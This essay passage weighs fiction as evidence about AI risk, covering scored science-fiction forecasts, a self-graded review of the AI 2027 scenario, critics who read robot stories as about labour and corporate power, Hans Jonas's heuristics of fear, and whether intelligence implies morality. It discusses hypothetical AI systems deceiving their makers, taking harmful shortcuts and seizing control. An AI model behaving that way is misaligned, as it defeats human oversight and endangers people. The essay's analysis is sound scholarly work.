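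Wells's novel also shows that a story can be useful to a reader without being evidence. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932, and the next year he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. He arranged to keep his patent on the idea secret, and later explained that he knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read Wells. The novel gave him no evidence about whether a chain reaction was possible, but it had led him to imagine the possible consequences before he had the idea.

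Wei Dai (2010), replying to Yudkowsky in *Fictional evidence vs fictional insight*, describes this kind of benefit in general terms. He argues that insight is distinct from evidence, and that fiction can provide insight even if it provides very little evidence. A perfect reasoner would not need insight, because it would already have every hypothesis in mind and have given each a sensible probability. People can think about only a few possibilities at a time, and they will not look for evidence about one that has never occurred to them. So for Wei Dai, one main form of insight is a hypothesis that a person had never considered but should have taken seriously from the start.

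Suppose, for example, that the owner of the bottle factory gives his new machine a 50 percent chance of working to his benefit and a 50 percent chance of breaking down. He has left no probability for a machine that works perfectly and ruins him. Reading "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" might make him think of this third possibility. He can't learn from the poem how likely it is, but he can now check his warehouse for signs of it.

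Wei Dai agrees with Yudkowsky that some people let *The Matrix* and *The Terminator* dominate their thoughts about the future, and asks whether readers can learn to tell an insight from a distraction. Telling them apart isn't always easy. One reader who replied to him had once felt that *Nineteen Eighty-Four* offered an amazingly useful perspective, but later decided that it had mostly made them paranoid.

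Another reader's reply suggests a way to do it. This reader said they had learned the idea of an agent that pursues its goal efficiently from the T-1000, the shape-changing assassin in *Terminator 2*. They also pointed out that a real T-1000 would have succeeded once it had a clear line of sight to its target, and that Skynet could have sent a nuclear bomb back in time instead of a robot. The idea of an efficient agent still makes sense without the film, but the long chase is there because the film has to last two hours.

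The same test works on other stories. The machines in *The Matrix* keep people in capsules as a source of power, but a human body gives off less energy than its food contains, so the machines would get more by burning the food. The capsules have no purpose apart from the plot. Wiener's point about the broom passes easily, since he could also make it with a bottle factory. But a reader needs to know something about energy or machines to apply the test, and people who know a lot about a subject need stories about it least.

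### How well science-fiction writers forecast

If writers think carefully about the future before they alter it to suit a plot, their work might contain better ideas than the selection argument suggests. But Asimov did not claim to be good at prediction. According to the magazine Big Issue, he liked to say that his story "Everest", which predicted that nobody would ever climb the mountain, came out seven months after Hillary and Tenzing reached the top.

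For a more systematic check, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, asked the research firm Arb to score old predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because people often call them the "Big Three" of science fiction, and because they were famous for being entertaining rather than for being right. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and marked each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. It also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (generally known already) to 5 (no existing trend pointed to it). The results below come from Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* and cover predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. The percentages leave out ambiguous predictions, and "difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

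| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Share correct | Share correct, difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

Some of Asimov's correct predictions are impressive. In 1964 he wrote that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke foresaw that people would be able to contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing their location, but he also expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. Heinlein correctly predicted that there would be no time travel, but he predicted in one place that the common cold would still have no cure and in another that it would have one.

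Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022), concludes that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". That seems about right, although nobody can say exactly what a good score would be. Getting half of the predictions right would be remarkable for detailed claims about telephones fifty years ahead, but poor for coin tosses. The difficulty ratings are meant to account for this, but the scorers made them decades later, when they already knew the outcomes. Karnofsky also has an argument to defend, since he wants people to take long-range forecasts about AI seriously.

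Arb tested predictions these writers made in essays and interviews, where they did not need a plot, and never used their fiction as a source. Asimov's decent record is therefore compatible with Yudkowsky's argument, because a writer can be good at predicting what telephones will do and still choose whichever future makes the best novel when he writes fiction.

### A forecast in the form of a story

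*AI 2027* is closer to a real test, because it is a forecast written as a story. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it in April 2025. The story follows an invented company called OpenBrain, whose AI systems learn to do all its programming during 2027 and become far more intelligent than people by the end of the year. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone. Unlike a film, it gives dates and figures for many of its details, so readers can check them.

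In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, checked its early predictions in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that progress on quantitative measures had run at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace, so a year of real progress covers about eight months of the story. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | What happened |
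|---|---|---|
| Best score by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| First $500 billion valuation | June | October |
| Leading company's head start over rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65 percent figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo chose the less flattering method, averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over the individual predictions would have given 75 percent, or a median of 84 percent, because seven of the fifteen were about computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule. On another measure, the length of coding task that AI systems can complete 80 percent of the time, progress was either slightly faster than predicted or a third slower. The slower figure comes from comparing progress with the graph the group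 originally published, which contained an error.

The authors graded their own work, but an outside check was no less favorable. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that the scenario's specific predictions for August 2025 seemed to have come true in September. The authors also admit that some of their correct predictions were easy, such as their description of how companies train AI systems, which was already accurate when they published it.

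On the whole, this story exaggerated the speed of progress, as good-story bias might lead one to expect, but people who were only filling in numbers made a similar mistake. Respondents to a forecasting survey expected the best score on the same bug-fixing test to reach 88 percent by the end of 2025, and it reached 81. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also discusses forecasters' tendency to overshoot that year. The survey respondents underestimated revenue, expecting only about half of what the leading AI companies earned, while the story's figure for OpenAI was close. One scenario and one survey are limited evidence, but they give no sign that writing a story made the forecast worse.

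The 2025 chapters are also the least dramatic part of *AI 2027*. They describe unreliable assistants that order burritos, programmers who hand over more of their work, and companies that raise a lot of money. People who follow the industry closely could predict all this accurately without knowing whether an AI system will one day deceive its makers and take control. The selection argument applies mainly to the later chapters, where an author has the strongest reason to choose exciting events and nobody can check the predictions yet.

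The conjunction problem is not a serious one for the AI Futures Project, which never needed its whole story to come true. It grades each prediction separately and uses the results to adjust the dates. In the story, AI goes from fully automated programming to superintelligence in 2027. On the February figures, that rise would start in mid-2028 and end in mid-2030. Kokotajlo's own median date for the automation of programming was then 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. The project updated its forecasts again in April and August 2026, but by early October it had not published a second set of grades.

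Readers have found it harder to separate the forecast from the story. The title includes the year, and in January 2026 the group published a post correcting common misunderstandings about how its timelines had changed. Yudkowsky had warned in 2007 that when an author gives a long list of uncertain details a short label, people treat them as a single thing.

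## The case that the fear is about people and power

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Pinker all criticise the stories as forecasts. Other critics, most of them writers and literary scholars, object to reading them as forecasts at all. They think stories about artificial servants are really about human beings: who does the work, who profits from it, and what those in charge prefer not to notice. On this view, a reader who finishes *R.U.R.* worried about robots has judged the factory's owners too leniently.

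### What Capek said about his robots

Capek lived to see audiences misread his play. In 1935 he read that a Moscow film studio had made a picture in which mechanical robots trample the world, and he replied in a newspaper column, translated as *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself* (1996). He wrote that he had imagined robots made of a chemical substance that behaves like living matter, not machines. He refused "with outright horror" any responsibility for the idea that life, love or rebellion could awaken in cogwheels. He had meant to protest against people who believed in machines more than in life, but the public had enthusiastically taken up mechanical robots, and he admitted defeat.

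His earlier comments were also mostly about people. In some that the technology analyst John Jordan quotes in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’*, Capek explained that old Rossum, who first tries to make an artificial man, wants to prove God unnecessary, while young Rossum only wants to manufacture. The Czech novelist Ivan Klíma, in *Čapek’s Modern Apocalypse*, sees the play as a conflict between Domin, who wants to free humanity from work all at once, and Alquist, who would rather lay one brick than make grandiose plans. Klíma thinks Capek was most afraid of people who feel entitled to remake the world to suit their own idea of it.

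All this is good evidence about what the play means, but it is little evidence about machines. Capek called himself a scientific layman, and he wrote the play before anyone had built an electronic computer. He thought machines could not rebel because they could not be alive, but an AI can be misaligned without being alive or conscious. He also told the *Saturday Review* that "the product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands", which is close to what Wiener said about automation decades later. So even by his own account, the play was not only about employers and profit.

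### Robot revolts as slave revolts

Another common reading treats the Robots as slaves. Bolton (2024) explains in *Prove You're Not a Robot* that the Czech word *robota* could mean the labour that serfs owed their lords, a system the Austrian Empire abolished after the revolutions of 1848. Bolton doubts the usual claim that "robot" comes directly from this word. Karel Capek was thinking of calling his workers "Labori" when his brother Josef, who was painting, muttered "Robots" with a brush in his mouth. Nobody knows what Josef had in mind, but Karel was certainly thinking about slavery. Six months before the play was published, he reviewed a book about work and described machines as "slaves of iron" that had made human slaves unnecessary. In the play, Domin wants to turn all of humanity into an aristocracy supported by mechanical serfs.

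The managers also plan like slaveholders. According to an early American press notice that appears in the online literary journal Blackbird (2022), they decide that once they have put down the revolt they will make "national Robots" of various colours, with a different language for each group, so that the Robots will hate one another and never unite again. Rulers have often used this tactic against workers and subjects, but it would be a strange precaution against a mechanical fault.

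If the Robots stand for exploited people, the obvious lesson is to stop exploiting people, which teaches engineers little about software. But Wiener used slavery to make a point about actual machines. He wrote in 1960 that slavery, apart from being cruel, contradicts itself. An owner wants a slave to be intelligent enough to be useful and also subservient, but Wiener thought that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He imagined a clever Greek philosopher owned by a less intelligent Roman, and supposed that such slaves must often have controlled their masters. He expected that as machines became more capable, they would come closer to dominating people in the same way.

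Wiener doesn't name any such Greek, and the comparison is loose, because a slave has a life he would rather be living and a machine may not. But the example doesn't depend on a revolt. A Roman who cannot follow his own accounts has to accept what his slave tells him about them, even if the slave is loyal. The same is true of an owner who cannot check a machine's advice, whether or not the machine wants anything. Wiener does not prove that intelligence and deference cannot be combined, and Russell tries to combine them by proposing machines that are uncertain what people want.

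### Literal readings and who gets the blame

Teresa Heffernan, a professor of English at Saint Mary's University in Halifax, Canada, thinks it is harmful to read these stories literally. *Orga is not Mecha* (Heffernan, 2023) takes its title from Spielberg's film *A.I.*, in which "orga" are living beings and "mecha" are machines. She reads the film as a fable about a company that keeps promising to turn one into the other while the seas rise around its headquarters.

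Heffernan traces the fear of superintelligent machines to a misreading of Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose characters are so afraid of machines evolving that they destroy every invention of the previous 271 years. Butler later explained that he was mocking bad analogies by applying Darwin's theory to things that are not alive. But in 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*. In the 1960s his wartime colleague I. J. Good wrote that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously. Good then advised Kubrick on *2001*, and AI researchers came to hope they could match its computer, HAL. She describes this as a circle in which fiction inspires scientists and their predictions inspire more fiction.

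Heffernan argues that when people forget a fiction is a fiction, it becomes a myth, and myths tend to serve the powerful. In the myth of the rogue machine, the machine is the one that acts, so people pay less attention to the companies that build AI and their energy use, surveillance, hidden low-paid labour and growing wealth. Heffernan accepts that some of those who warn about AI believe what they say. She explains their fear as psychological displacement, in which they cannot admit the damage their industry does and so fear a machine instead.

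Companies do sometimes try to shift responsibility in this way. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal decided a case in which Air Canada denied liability for wrong information its website chatbot had given a passenger about bereavement fares. The tribunal said the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay. Heffernan's complaint fits this case well. However, nobody intended the chatbot to mislead passengers, and we can accept that while still holding the company responsible.

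Heffernan's history of the idea is less convincing. Turing mentions *Erewhon* to illustrate his prediction, but he bases it on the claims that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every such task could design even better machines. Either argument may be wrong, but neither depends on fiction. Heffernan also lists the technology billionaires who have funded institutes that study these risks. Their money may explain why the idea spread, but it doesn't affect whether the idea is true.

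Some people in the industry share her dislike of science-fiction language. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, complains about it in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), but he also writes that the world is considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than it was in 2023. His company sells AI, so readers have reason to question his motives, but pointing out that *Erewhon* is a satire would not rebut his claim about the danger.

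### The companies that resemble the monster

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang makes a similar argument about technology companies. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang points out that technology companies already behave this way. They want to grow exponentially and destroy their competitors, and they worry little about the damage they cause. For example, when Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings.

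Chiang found it odd that an AI could solve problems beyond any human and yet never ask whether its plan was a good idea. Then he realised that corporations behave the same way. The people who run them are presumably capable of such insight, but the market does not reward them for using it. He concludes that Silicon Valley has imagined a devil "in their own image".

Chiang thinks the fears are probably genuine. He considers the theory that technology companies spread them as a distraction, but rejects it because Mark Zuckerberg, who would have had good reason to do so, was complacent about AI. Chiang thinks the fears come from the way technologists think and are not evidence of what machines will do.

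The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He objects that anyone can find a resemblance between people and the things they worry about. By the same method, he jokes, one could argue that physicists believe in black holes because star physicists suck up all the money that should go to the humanities. He adds that Bostrom and Yudkowsky developed the theory before Silicon Valley took an interest in it. Wiener gave his warnings before any of the companies Chiang criticises existed.

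But Alexander's best reply is to accept the comparison. He says corporations and advanced AI systems would both be non-human optimisers, so some similarities are natural. The people who work at Facebook know that its users value time with their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. If Chiang is right about corporations, the world already contains thousands of examples of what Pinker thought absurd, something brilliant that still makes a disaster of a simple goal. A company that pursues profit without restraint has plenty of intelligence and very little moral direction, even though everyone in it has a conscience. Chiang finds it ironic that people want to give AI good goals when society has failed to do this for corporations. That failure also seems like a good reason to expect difficulty with AI.

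The comparison with corporations doesn't show how bad the difficulty would be with AI. Corporations have done great harm without ending civilisation, partly because they depend on people who can quit, leak documents, sue them or shop elsewhere. A machine that needed no employees would be free of some of these limits. However, developers can test a copy of an AI system thousands of times before releasing it, which nobody can do with a company.

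### What follows about machines

Critics in this group claim that robot stories are about labour, profit and the people in charge. Some of them also claim that worrying about what machines might do by themselves is a distraction. The first claim is fairly well supported for *R.U.R.*, because Capek's own comments on it were mostly about people. Butler's explanation of *Erewhon* supports only the narrower point that he was not making a forecast. But even if the first claim were true of every robot story, machines could still be dangerous, just as plague is a real disease even though many readers take Albert Camus's novel *The Plague* to be about the German occupation of France.

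The word "distraction" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the danger is imaginary, or that talking about it draws attention away from harm that is already happening, which could be true even if the danger is real. Researchers can measure how such talk affects public attention, but this would not establish whether a machine could get out of control.

The critics need arguments about machines to show that the danger is imaginary, and Chiang offers two. One is that superintelligence is so poorly defined that people could just as well imagine a kind genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time on obscure theorems. A reader of Alexander's blog replied that a sufficiently powerful mathematician would want to turn people's atoms into more brain so that it could prove better theorems. This is instrumental convergence, which Chiang's essay does not address. His other argument is that the methods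 behind the best Go program of 2017 were no use in the physical world, where no robot could yet walk into a kitchen and scramble eggs. This was a reasonable comment on the technology of the time, but an AI agent that can write programs and send messages does not need a body to cause harm.

The writer and lawyer Matthew Butterick holds a more cautious version of the position. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, he argues that AI could gradually corrode democracy by concentrating capital, even if it works exactly as intended and nobody uses it maliciously. He says that this deserves more consideration among the risks of AI, which does not rule out the others. This version is the easiest to defend because it does not assume that machines are harmless.

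### Evidence that would separate the two views

If the whole danger lies with owners, harmful behaviour by AI systems should usually serve somebody's interests. The Uber loans that Chiang describes fit this pattern, since the company gained drivers, but Wiener's bottle factory does not, because its owner goes bankrupt. A useful test after any incident is whether the people in charge wanted the result or made money from it. If they lost by it and had tried to prevent it, greed alone cannot explain it.

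Researchers could also compare systems with different owners. Suppose a company and a charity train similar systems, and the company's system takes harmful shortcuts in 10 percent of its tasks. If the charity's system does so in 1 percent, that would support Chiang's explanation. If the charity's figure is also 10 percent, the training method is probably the cause. At 6 percent, commercial pressure might account for four of the ten percentage points and something else for the other six. The comparison would be imperfect, because the charity would probably borrow methods that companies developed while competing. A second test would keep the owner and incentives the same and check whether unwanted behaviour becomes more common as the systems become more capable.

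The causes of real incidents will often be harder to separate. A company in a hurry may skip a check that would have caught its system doing something nobody wanted. The resulting harm depends on both the company's haste and the system's behaviour, so an investigator who found the skipped check would still have to explain why the system behaved as it did.

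## The case for using fear as a method

Most critics of the stories judge a fear by its accuracy. They ask whether a machine really would want power, or whether the real danger is its owner. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993) thought a fear could be useful before anyone knew whether it was accurate. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (German 1979, English 1984), he recommended imagining the worst effects of a technology in order to learn what people must protect from it. He called this the *heuristics of fear*, a heuristic being a method of discovery. He was thinking mainly of ecological damage and biotechnology, but later writers have applied the method to AI.

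### Why this fear takes effort

Jonas argued that people's power to change themselves and their surroundings grows exponentially, while their ability to foresee the results tends to shrink, according to *Technology Philosophy and Faith* in the Claremont Review of Books. Small decisions add up to a common practice whose remote effects nobody can work out by analogy with the past. *The Heuristics of Fear* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015) adds that Jonas thought many of these effects were cumulative and irreversible. Wiener's remedy for a bad instruction was to watch the results and correct it, but Jonas worried about cases in which the results arrive too late for correction.

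Jonas did not think people would fear the right things by themselves. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, explains that Jonas worried less about nuclear war than about slow disasters caused by rising production, consumption and population. Anyone can picture dying in a nuclear war, so ordinary fear already helps people to avoid one. Most victims of a slow disaster are not born yet, and people feel little for them. Jonas therefore made it a duty to imagine what might happen to them, and a further duty to let it move us. This is a deliberate attitude, unlike the panic that makes Goethe's apprentice reach for a hatchet.

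The fear Jonas recommends is also about what people do. In Franzini Tibaldeo's account, Jonas thought technology leads people to believe, falsely, that they can have unlimited power and be innocent of what they do with it. So someone who shares Heffernan's or Chiang's suspicion of technology companies could use Jonas's method without shifting the focus to rebellious machines.

Jonas did not want fear to be the final consideration or to paralyse anyone. He accepted that hope and daring should guide people in some periods, but he didn't think his own was one of them. He also said that people prophesy doom "to avert its coming", which makes their prophecies hard to assess. For example, programmers spent years repairing software before 1 January 2000, and little went wrong that day. That outcome alone doesn't show whether the warnings were mistaken or had worked.

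### Learning what matters by imagining its loss

Jonas thought people discover what is at stake only when they realise they could lose it. He also argued that people know what they do not want much sooner than what they want, so a moral philosopher should consult fears before wishes.

Jonas described the procedure as an unusual kind of casuistry, which is moral reasoning from cases. A lawyer or priest usually tests a principle that everyone accepts on a new case. Jonas proposed inventing a case to discover a principle that nobody has stated yet. The case must be possible but need not be likely, because invented cases serve "not as proofs but as illustrations". AISafety.info draws almost the same distinction when it asks readers to treat King Midas as an illustration.

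Williamson's "With Folded Hands" shows how fear could work as a method. Suppose someone thinks a good machine is one that keeps people safe and happy. Then they read about robots ready to use lobotomy for the sake of general happiness, and they are horrified. They learn from this reaction that they also care about people running their own lives, which their idea of a good machine had left out. Because this discovery is about the reader's own values, it would be just as sound if nobody could ever build such a robot.

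This bears on Wiener's worry about the conditions an owner leaves unsaid. The owner omits most of them because he has never had to think about them. Imagining a disaster is one way to find some of them, but not all, while there is still time. A designer who finds one still has to build a machine that satisfies it.

A strong feeling of horror can also be wrong. Many people recoiled from in vitro fertilisation before it became an ordinary treatment, and what they feared for turned out to be safe, or not worth protecting. Franzini Tibaldeo notes that Bostrom, who favours using technology to enhance human beings, has criticised Jonas as a conservative thinker. This is a fair worry about the method, since people who consult their fears may find only that they like what they are used to. But a mistake at this stage does little harm, because someone who has frightened themselves with a story can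 still think the matter over before banning anything.

### When the bad prognosis should count for more

Jonas also concluded that when the stakes are enormous and nobody can predict the outcome, people should give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss. He based this rule on what he called an ethical axiom, that people must never stake humanity's existence or its essence "in the hazards of action".

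In an invented example, a new technology has a 99 percent chance of gaining 100 units of whatever people value and a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000. Its expected value, the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000, or 89. Someone who decides by expected value would go ahead. Jonas's axiom gives no reason to object if the loss is money, but if the loss is humanity itself, his rule is to refrain, however high the expected value.

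An economist could reply that 1,000 is an absurdly low figure for the loss from human extinction. If the loss is set at one million, the same 1 percent chance makes the expected value about minus 9,900, and the economist refrains too. The disagreement returns when the danger becomes very unlikely.

| Chance of loss | Size of loss | Expected value | Decision by expected value | Jonas's rule if the loss is humanity |
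|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | +89 | Go ahead | Refrain |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 | −9,901 | Refrain | Refrain |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | about +99 | Go ahead | Refrain |

Unlike a cautious economist, Jonas refused to put any finite value on humanity. He admitted that he could not prove the axiom. He compared it with the claim that it is better for there to be a world than for there to be none, which he thought equally persuasive and equally impossible to prove. But he did offer a reason for it. Responsibility can exist only while people do, so keeping them in existence comes before any other responsibility.

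Irreversibility gives his rule some support. A company that took the original gamble 100 times could expect to end up 8,900 ahead, because its gains would outweigh its occasional losses. Humanity can't average its results this way, because it can't recover from extinction. If each gamble carries a 1 percent chance of extinction, the chance of surviving 100 of them is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. But the economist can allow for this by counting all the future gains that extinction would rule out, which makes the loss very large without showing that it is infinite.

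Taken literally, Jonas's rule against risking extinction for any benefit would also forbid nearly everything. Someone can imagine a route to extinction from almost any new technology, and the probability is never exactly zero. Jonas did not want to stop all progress, since he said that the headlong race of progress was over but guarded progress was not. He probably meant the rule for serious possibilities, so somebody has to judge which possibilities are serious.

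### Refraining has a worst case too

The same difficulty arises with the *precautionary principle*, roughly the rule that governments should not wait for proof of a grave danger before acting against it. Dinneen reports that scholars generally credit Jonas with laying its theoretical foundation, though he never used the name. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote *Laws of Fear: Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2005), is closely associated with the objection that holding back also has a worst case. If people must avoid the worst imaginable outcome, they have to consider what might happen if they do nothing, and they can't decide which course to take by fear alone.

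Suppose an advanced AI system has a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity. Suppose also that without the system, an engineered disease has a 2 percent chance of doing so, and that the system would certainly prevent this. Building the system and not building it both put humanity at stake, so Jonas's axiom forbids both. A person could compare the two figures and build the system, but that would mean deciding by probability. If the disease had only a 0.1 percent chance of wiping out humanity, the same comparison would favour not building the system.

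Jonas has a good reply to part of this. His axiom doesn't cover all risks, only those to humanity's existence and what he called its essence. If going ahead might end humanity, and refraining would at worst leave people poorer and sicker than they could have been, the first outcome is worse and the axiom clearly favors refraining. The objection then applies only when both choices put humanity at stake.

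He could also point out that people can usually reverse a decision to wait, but they can't always reverse its effects. A government can lift a ban after ten years, but the people whom a new drug would have saved in that time will still be dead. If the engineered disease arrives in the fourth year, nobody will be left to lift the ban. Waiting is safer only if its dangers are smaller than those of going ahead, and comparing them again requires an estimate.

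A third possible reply relies on the word "action" in Jonas's axiom. Perhaps he was forbidding people to gamble with humanity, but did not hold them equally responsible for a disaster they failed to prevent. This would break the tie, but it fits badly with the rest of his book. He wanted people to preserve "the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth", and someone who takes that duty seriously can't be indifferent to a plague just because human action didn't cause it.

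### Which horror to be afraid of

The method also doesn't determine which of many imaginable horrors deserves attention. One person imagines an AI that kills everyone. Another imagines that governments stop AI by putting every computer under permanent surveillance, and that a dictator inherits the system. A third fears that cautious countries will stop developing AI and a ruthless one will not. All three are bad prognoses about humanity's existence or essence, but they support different policies. People are likely to pick whichever they find most vivid, and good-story bias is a reason to distrust that choice.

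Jonas's answer was to have science supply the scenarios, through a "comparative futurology" that drew on the best knowledge available. He said that the philosopher "has nothing to say, only to listen" about where nature's limits lie. This would rule out some horrors, such as the human batteries in *The Matrix*, on physics alone. But it would not rank the scenarios that remain, and Jonas himself said that even the quantitative predictions of single sciences were still uncertain.

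Jonas also wrote that a moral truth discovered through an imagined case does not depend on how certain the scientific projections are. This holds for the reader of Williamson, who learned something from an impossible robot. But it does not help decide whether to ban a particular machine, because that decision depends on what the machine is likely to do. So his method is much better for finding out what to protect than for choosing how to protect it.

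People who think a fear is useful whether or not it is accurate may be tempted to exaggerate it. Jonas came close to this himself when he discussed the "dangerous game of mass deception" that Plato called the noble lie, and whether saving the planet might take a benign tyranny. Some critics have accused him of supporting eco-tyranny. Dinneen thinks these passages are examples of the method, in which Jonas frightens readers with what may become necessary so that they will change willingly first. Franzini Tibaldeo also reads them as provocations. They are probably right about his intentions, but an invented scenario is harmless only while everyone knows it is invented, because voters who mistake it for a forecast can't weigh it against anything else.

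### Jonas and the call to shut AI down

The Brazilian philosopher Fernando Henriques makes the most direct use of Jonas in the argument about AI. His *Entre a destruição e a redenção* ("Between Destruction and Redemption", 2025) defends an article that Yudkowsky wrote for *Time* magazine in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute had just published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky did not sign it because he thought six months was far too short. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt, with limits on computing power, tracking of specialised chips and, as a last resort, air strikes on data centres that broke the agreement.

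Henriques says he lacks the expertise to defend Yudkowsky on technical grounds, and relies on Jonas instead. He argues that, on Jonas's terms, a real possibility that AI will destroy humanity is enough reason to pause. He adds that everyone dies if the critics of AI are right and nobody stops, whereas if the enthusiasts are right and governments impose a halt anyway, the only result is a pause in technological development and in competition for profit. Yudkowsky also argues, in keeping with Jonas, that people who get superhuman AI wrong on the first attempt will not be alive to learn from it.

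That comparison leaves out most of the harm a halt might do. Henriques lists the air strikes earlier in his article, and a strike on a data centre belonging to a nuclear power could start a war. Even a peaceful halt would delay any medicines that AI might help to discover. A halt may be well worth these harms, but Henriques needs to weigh them, and he avoids doing so by calling the result a mere pause.

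His defence also changes Yudkowsky's argument. Yudkowsky called for a halt because he thought extinction was the most likely result of building a superhuman AI under anything like current conditions, not just a possible one. Someone who agrees with him does not need Jonas, because expected value already favours a halt. Henriques also asks people to act on a possibility, whereas Yudkowsky insisted in 2007 that a specific scenario needs a great deal of evidence before it deserves attention.

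The probability matters even at less extreme values. Henriques cites a survey published in 2022 in which AI experts gave a median estimate of 10 percent for the chance that people would fail to stop advanced AI from causing human extinction or something similarly bad. At 10 percent, the original gamble has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000, or minus 10. An economist would refuse it even with the loss valued at 1,000, which is absurdly low. Jonas's rule matters mainly to people who think the danger is much less likely than 10 percent, while for everyone else the argument is about whether the estimate is any good.

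Lawyers face a similar problem with the precautionary principle. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers how the principle applies to an existential threat from AI under international law, and describes it as meant for threats whose existence scientists dispute. One of its examples is a California bill, vetoed by the governor in 2024, that was aimed at harms from AI models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Legislators can reasonably prepare for a machine nobody has built, and Jonas would have thought it their duty to imagine one. But they also have to decide what evidence would let a developer go ahead.

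Henriques would keep development halted until data can rule out the bad prognoses. But data can only make a disaster look less likely, not rule it out, so if the mere possibility of disaster justifies a halt, it also justifies continuing that halt forever. Jonas's "guarded progress" requires an acceptable level of risk, which people have to set by estimating how real systems are likely to behave.

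## Whether intelligence brings morality with it

Any prediction of how advanced AI will behave depends on whether a very intelligent system would work out for itself how to behave well. If it would, a machine like Colossus could not exist, because a mind that could outplan two governments would also see that it ought not to threaten them. Intellect without morality would then be impossible, at least at the levels of intelligence that worry people most.

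### Rogues and scoundrels

In Book VII of the *Republic*, Plato describes wicked but clever men whose small souls see sharply whatever they look at. Because their sight serves evil, the sharper it is, the more harm they do. Plato thinks the same men would have seen the truth just as sharply if someone had freed them in childhood from the greed and pleasures that drag their gaze downwards.

In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls this ability cleverness, the power to achieve whatever goal a person has set. It deserves praise if the goal is noble and is mere villainy if the goal is bad. Practical wisdom requires cleverness but also requires recognizing the right goal. Aristotle thinks vice distorts people's view of the right goal, so only a good person can have practical wisdom. People who argue about AI usually call both abilities "intelligence", which causes some of their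 disagreements.

David Hume goes further in *A Treatise of Human Nature*. He thinks we use reason to discover facts, including the effects of our actions, but no fact moves a person who doesn't already want something. So he says it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. He adds that it is no more contrary to reason to choose his own ruin to spare a stranger slight discomfort. For Hume, a desire is unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief, or if the person picks means that won't work. He did not expect people to trade the world for a scratch, because he thought they naturally sympathise with one another. On his view, a machine would have such sympathy only if its makers or its training gave it some.

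Immanuel Kant begins the first section of his *Groundwork* by arguing that only a good will is good without qualification. Intelligence, courage and self-control can all serve a bad will. He says a scoundrel's coolness makes him far more dangerous and also more abominable.

All four were describing people. Clever criminals are good evidence that human intelligence does not guarantee morality, but someone could accept this and still think that a much more intelligent mind would be moral.

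### The hope that a greater mind would know better

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that nobody willingly chooses what he believes to be worse. On his account, someone who gives in to temptation overestimates a pleasure because it is near, much as a nearby object looks larger than a distant one of the same size, and he needs skill in measuring. If all wrongdoing were an error of this kind, a machine that measured perfectly would do no wrong. But the argument is about what is bad for the person choosing. To draw a conclusion about morality, Socrates also needs the claim, which he defends in the *Gorgias*, that doing injustice harms a person more than suffering it. It is hard to see how doing injustice would harm a machine whose only goal is to calculate pi.

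Kant also belongs on this side, despite his example of the scoundrel. He thought reason alone could recognise the moral law and move a person to obey it. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) describes him as holding that more rational beings have better moral insight and more motivation to act on it, which Hume denies. Kant could say that the scoundrel plans well but is not fully rational.

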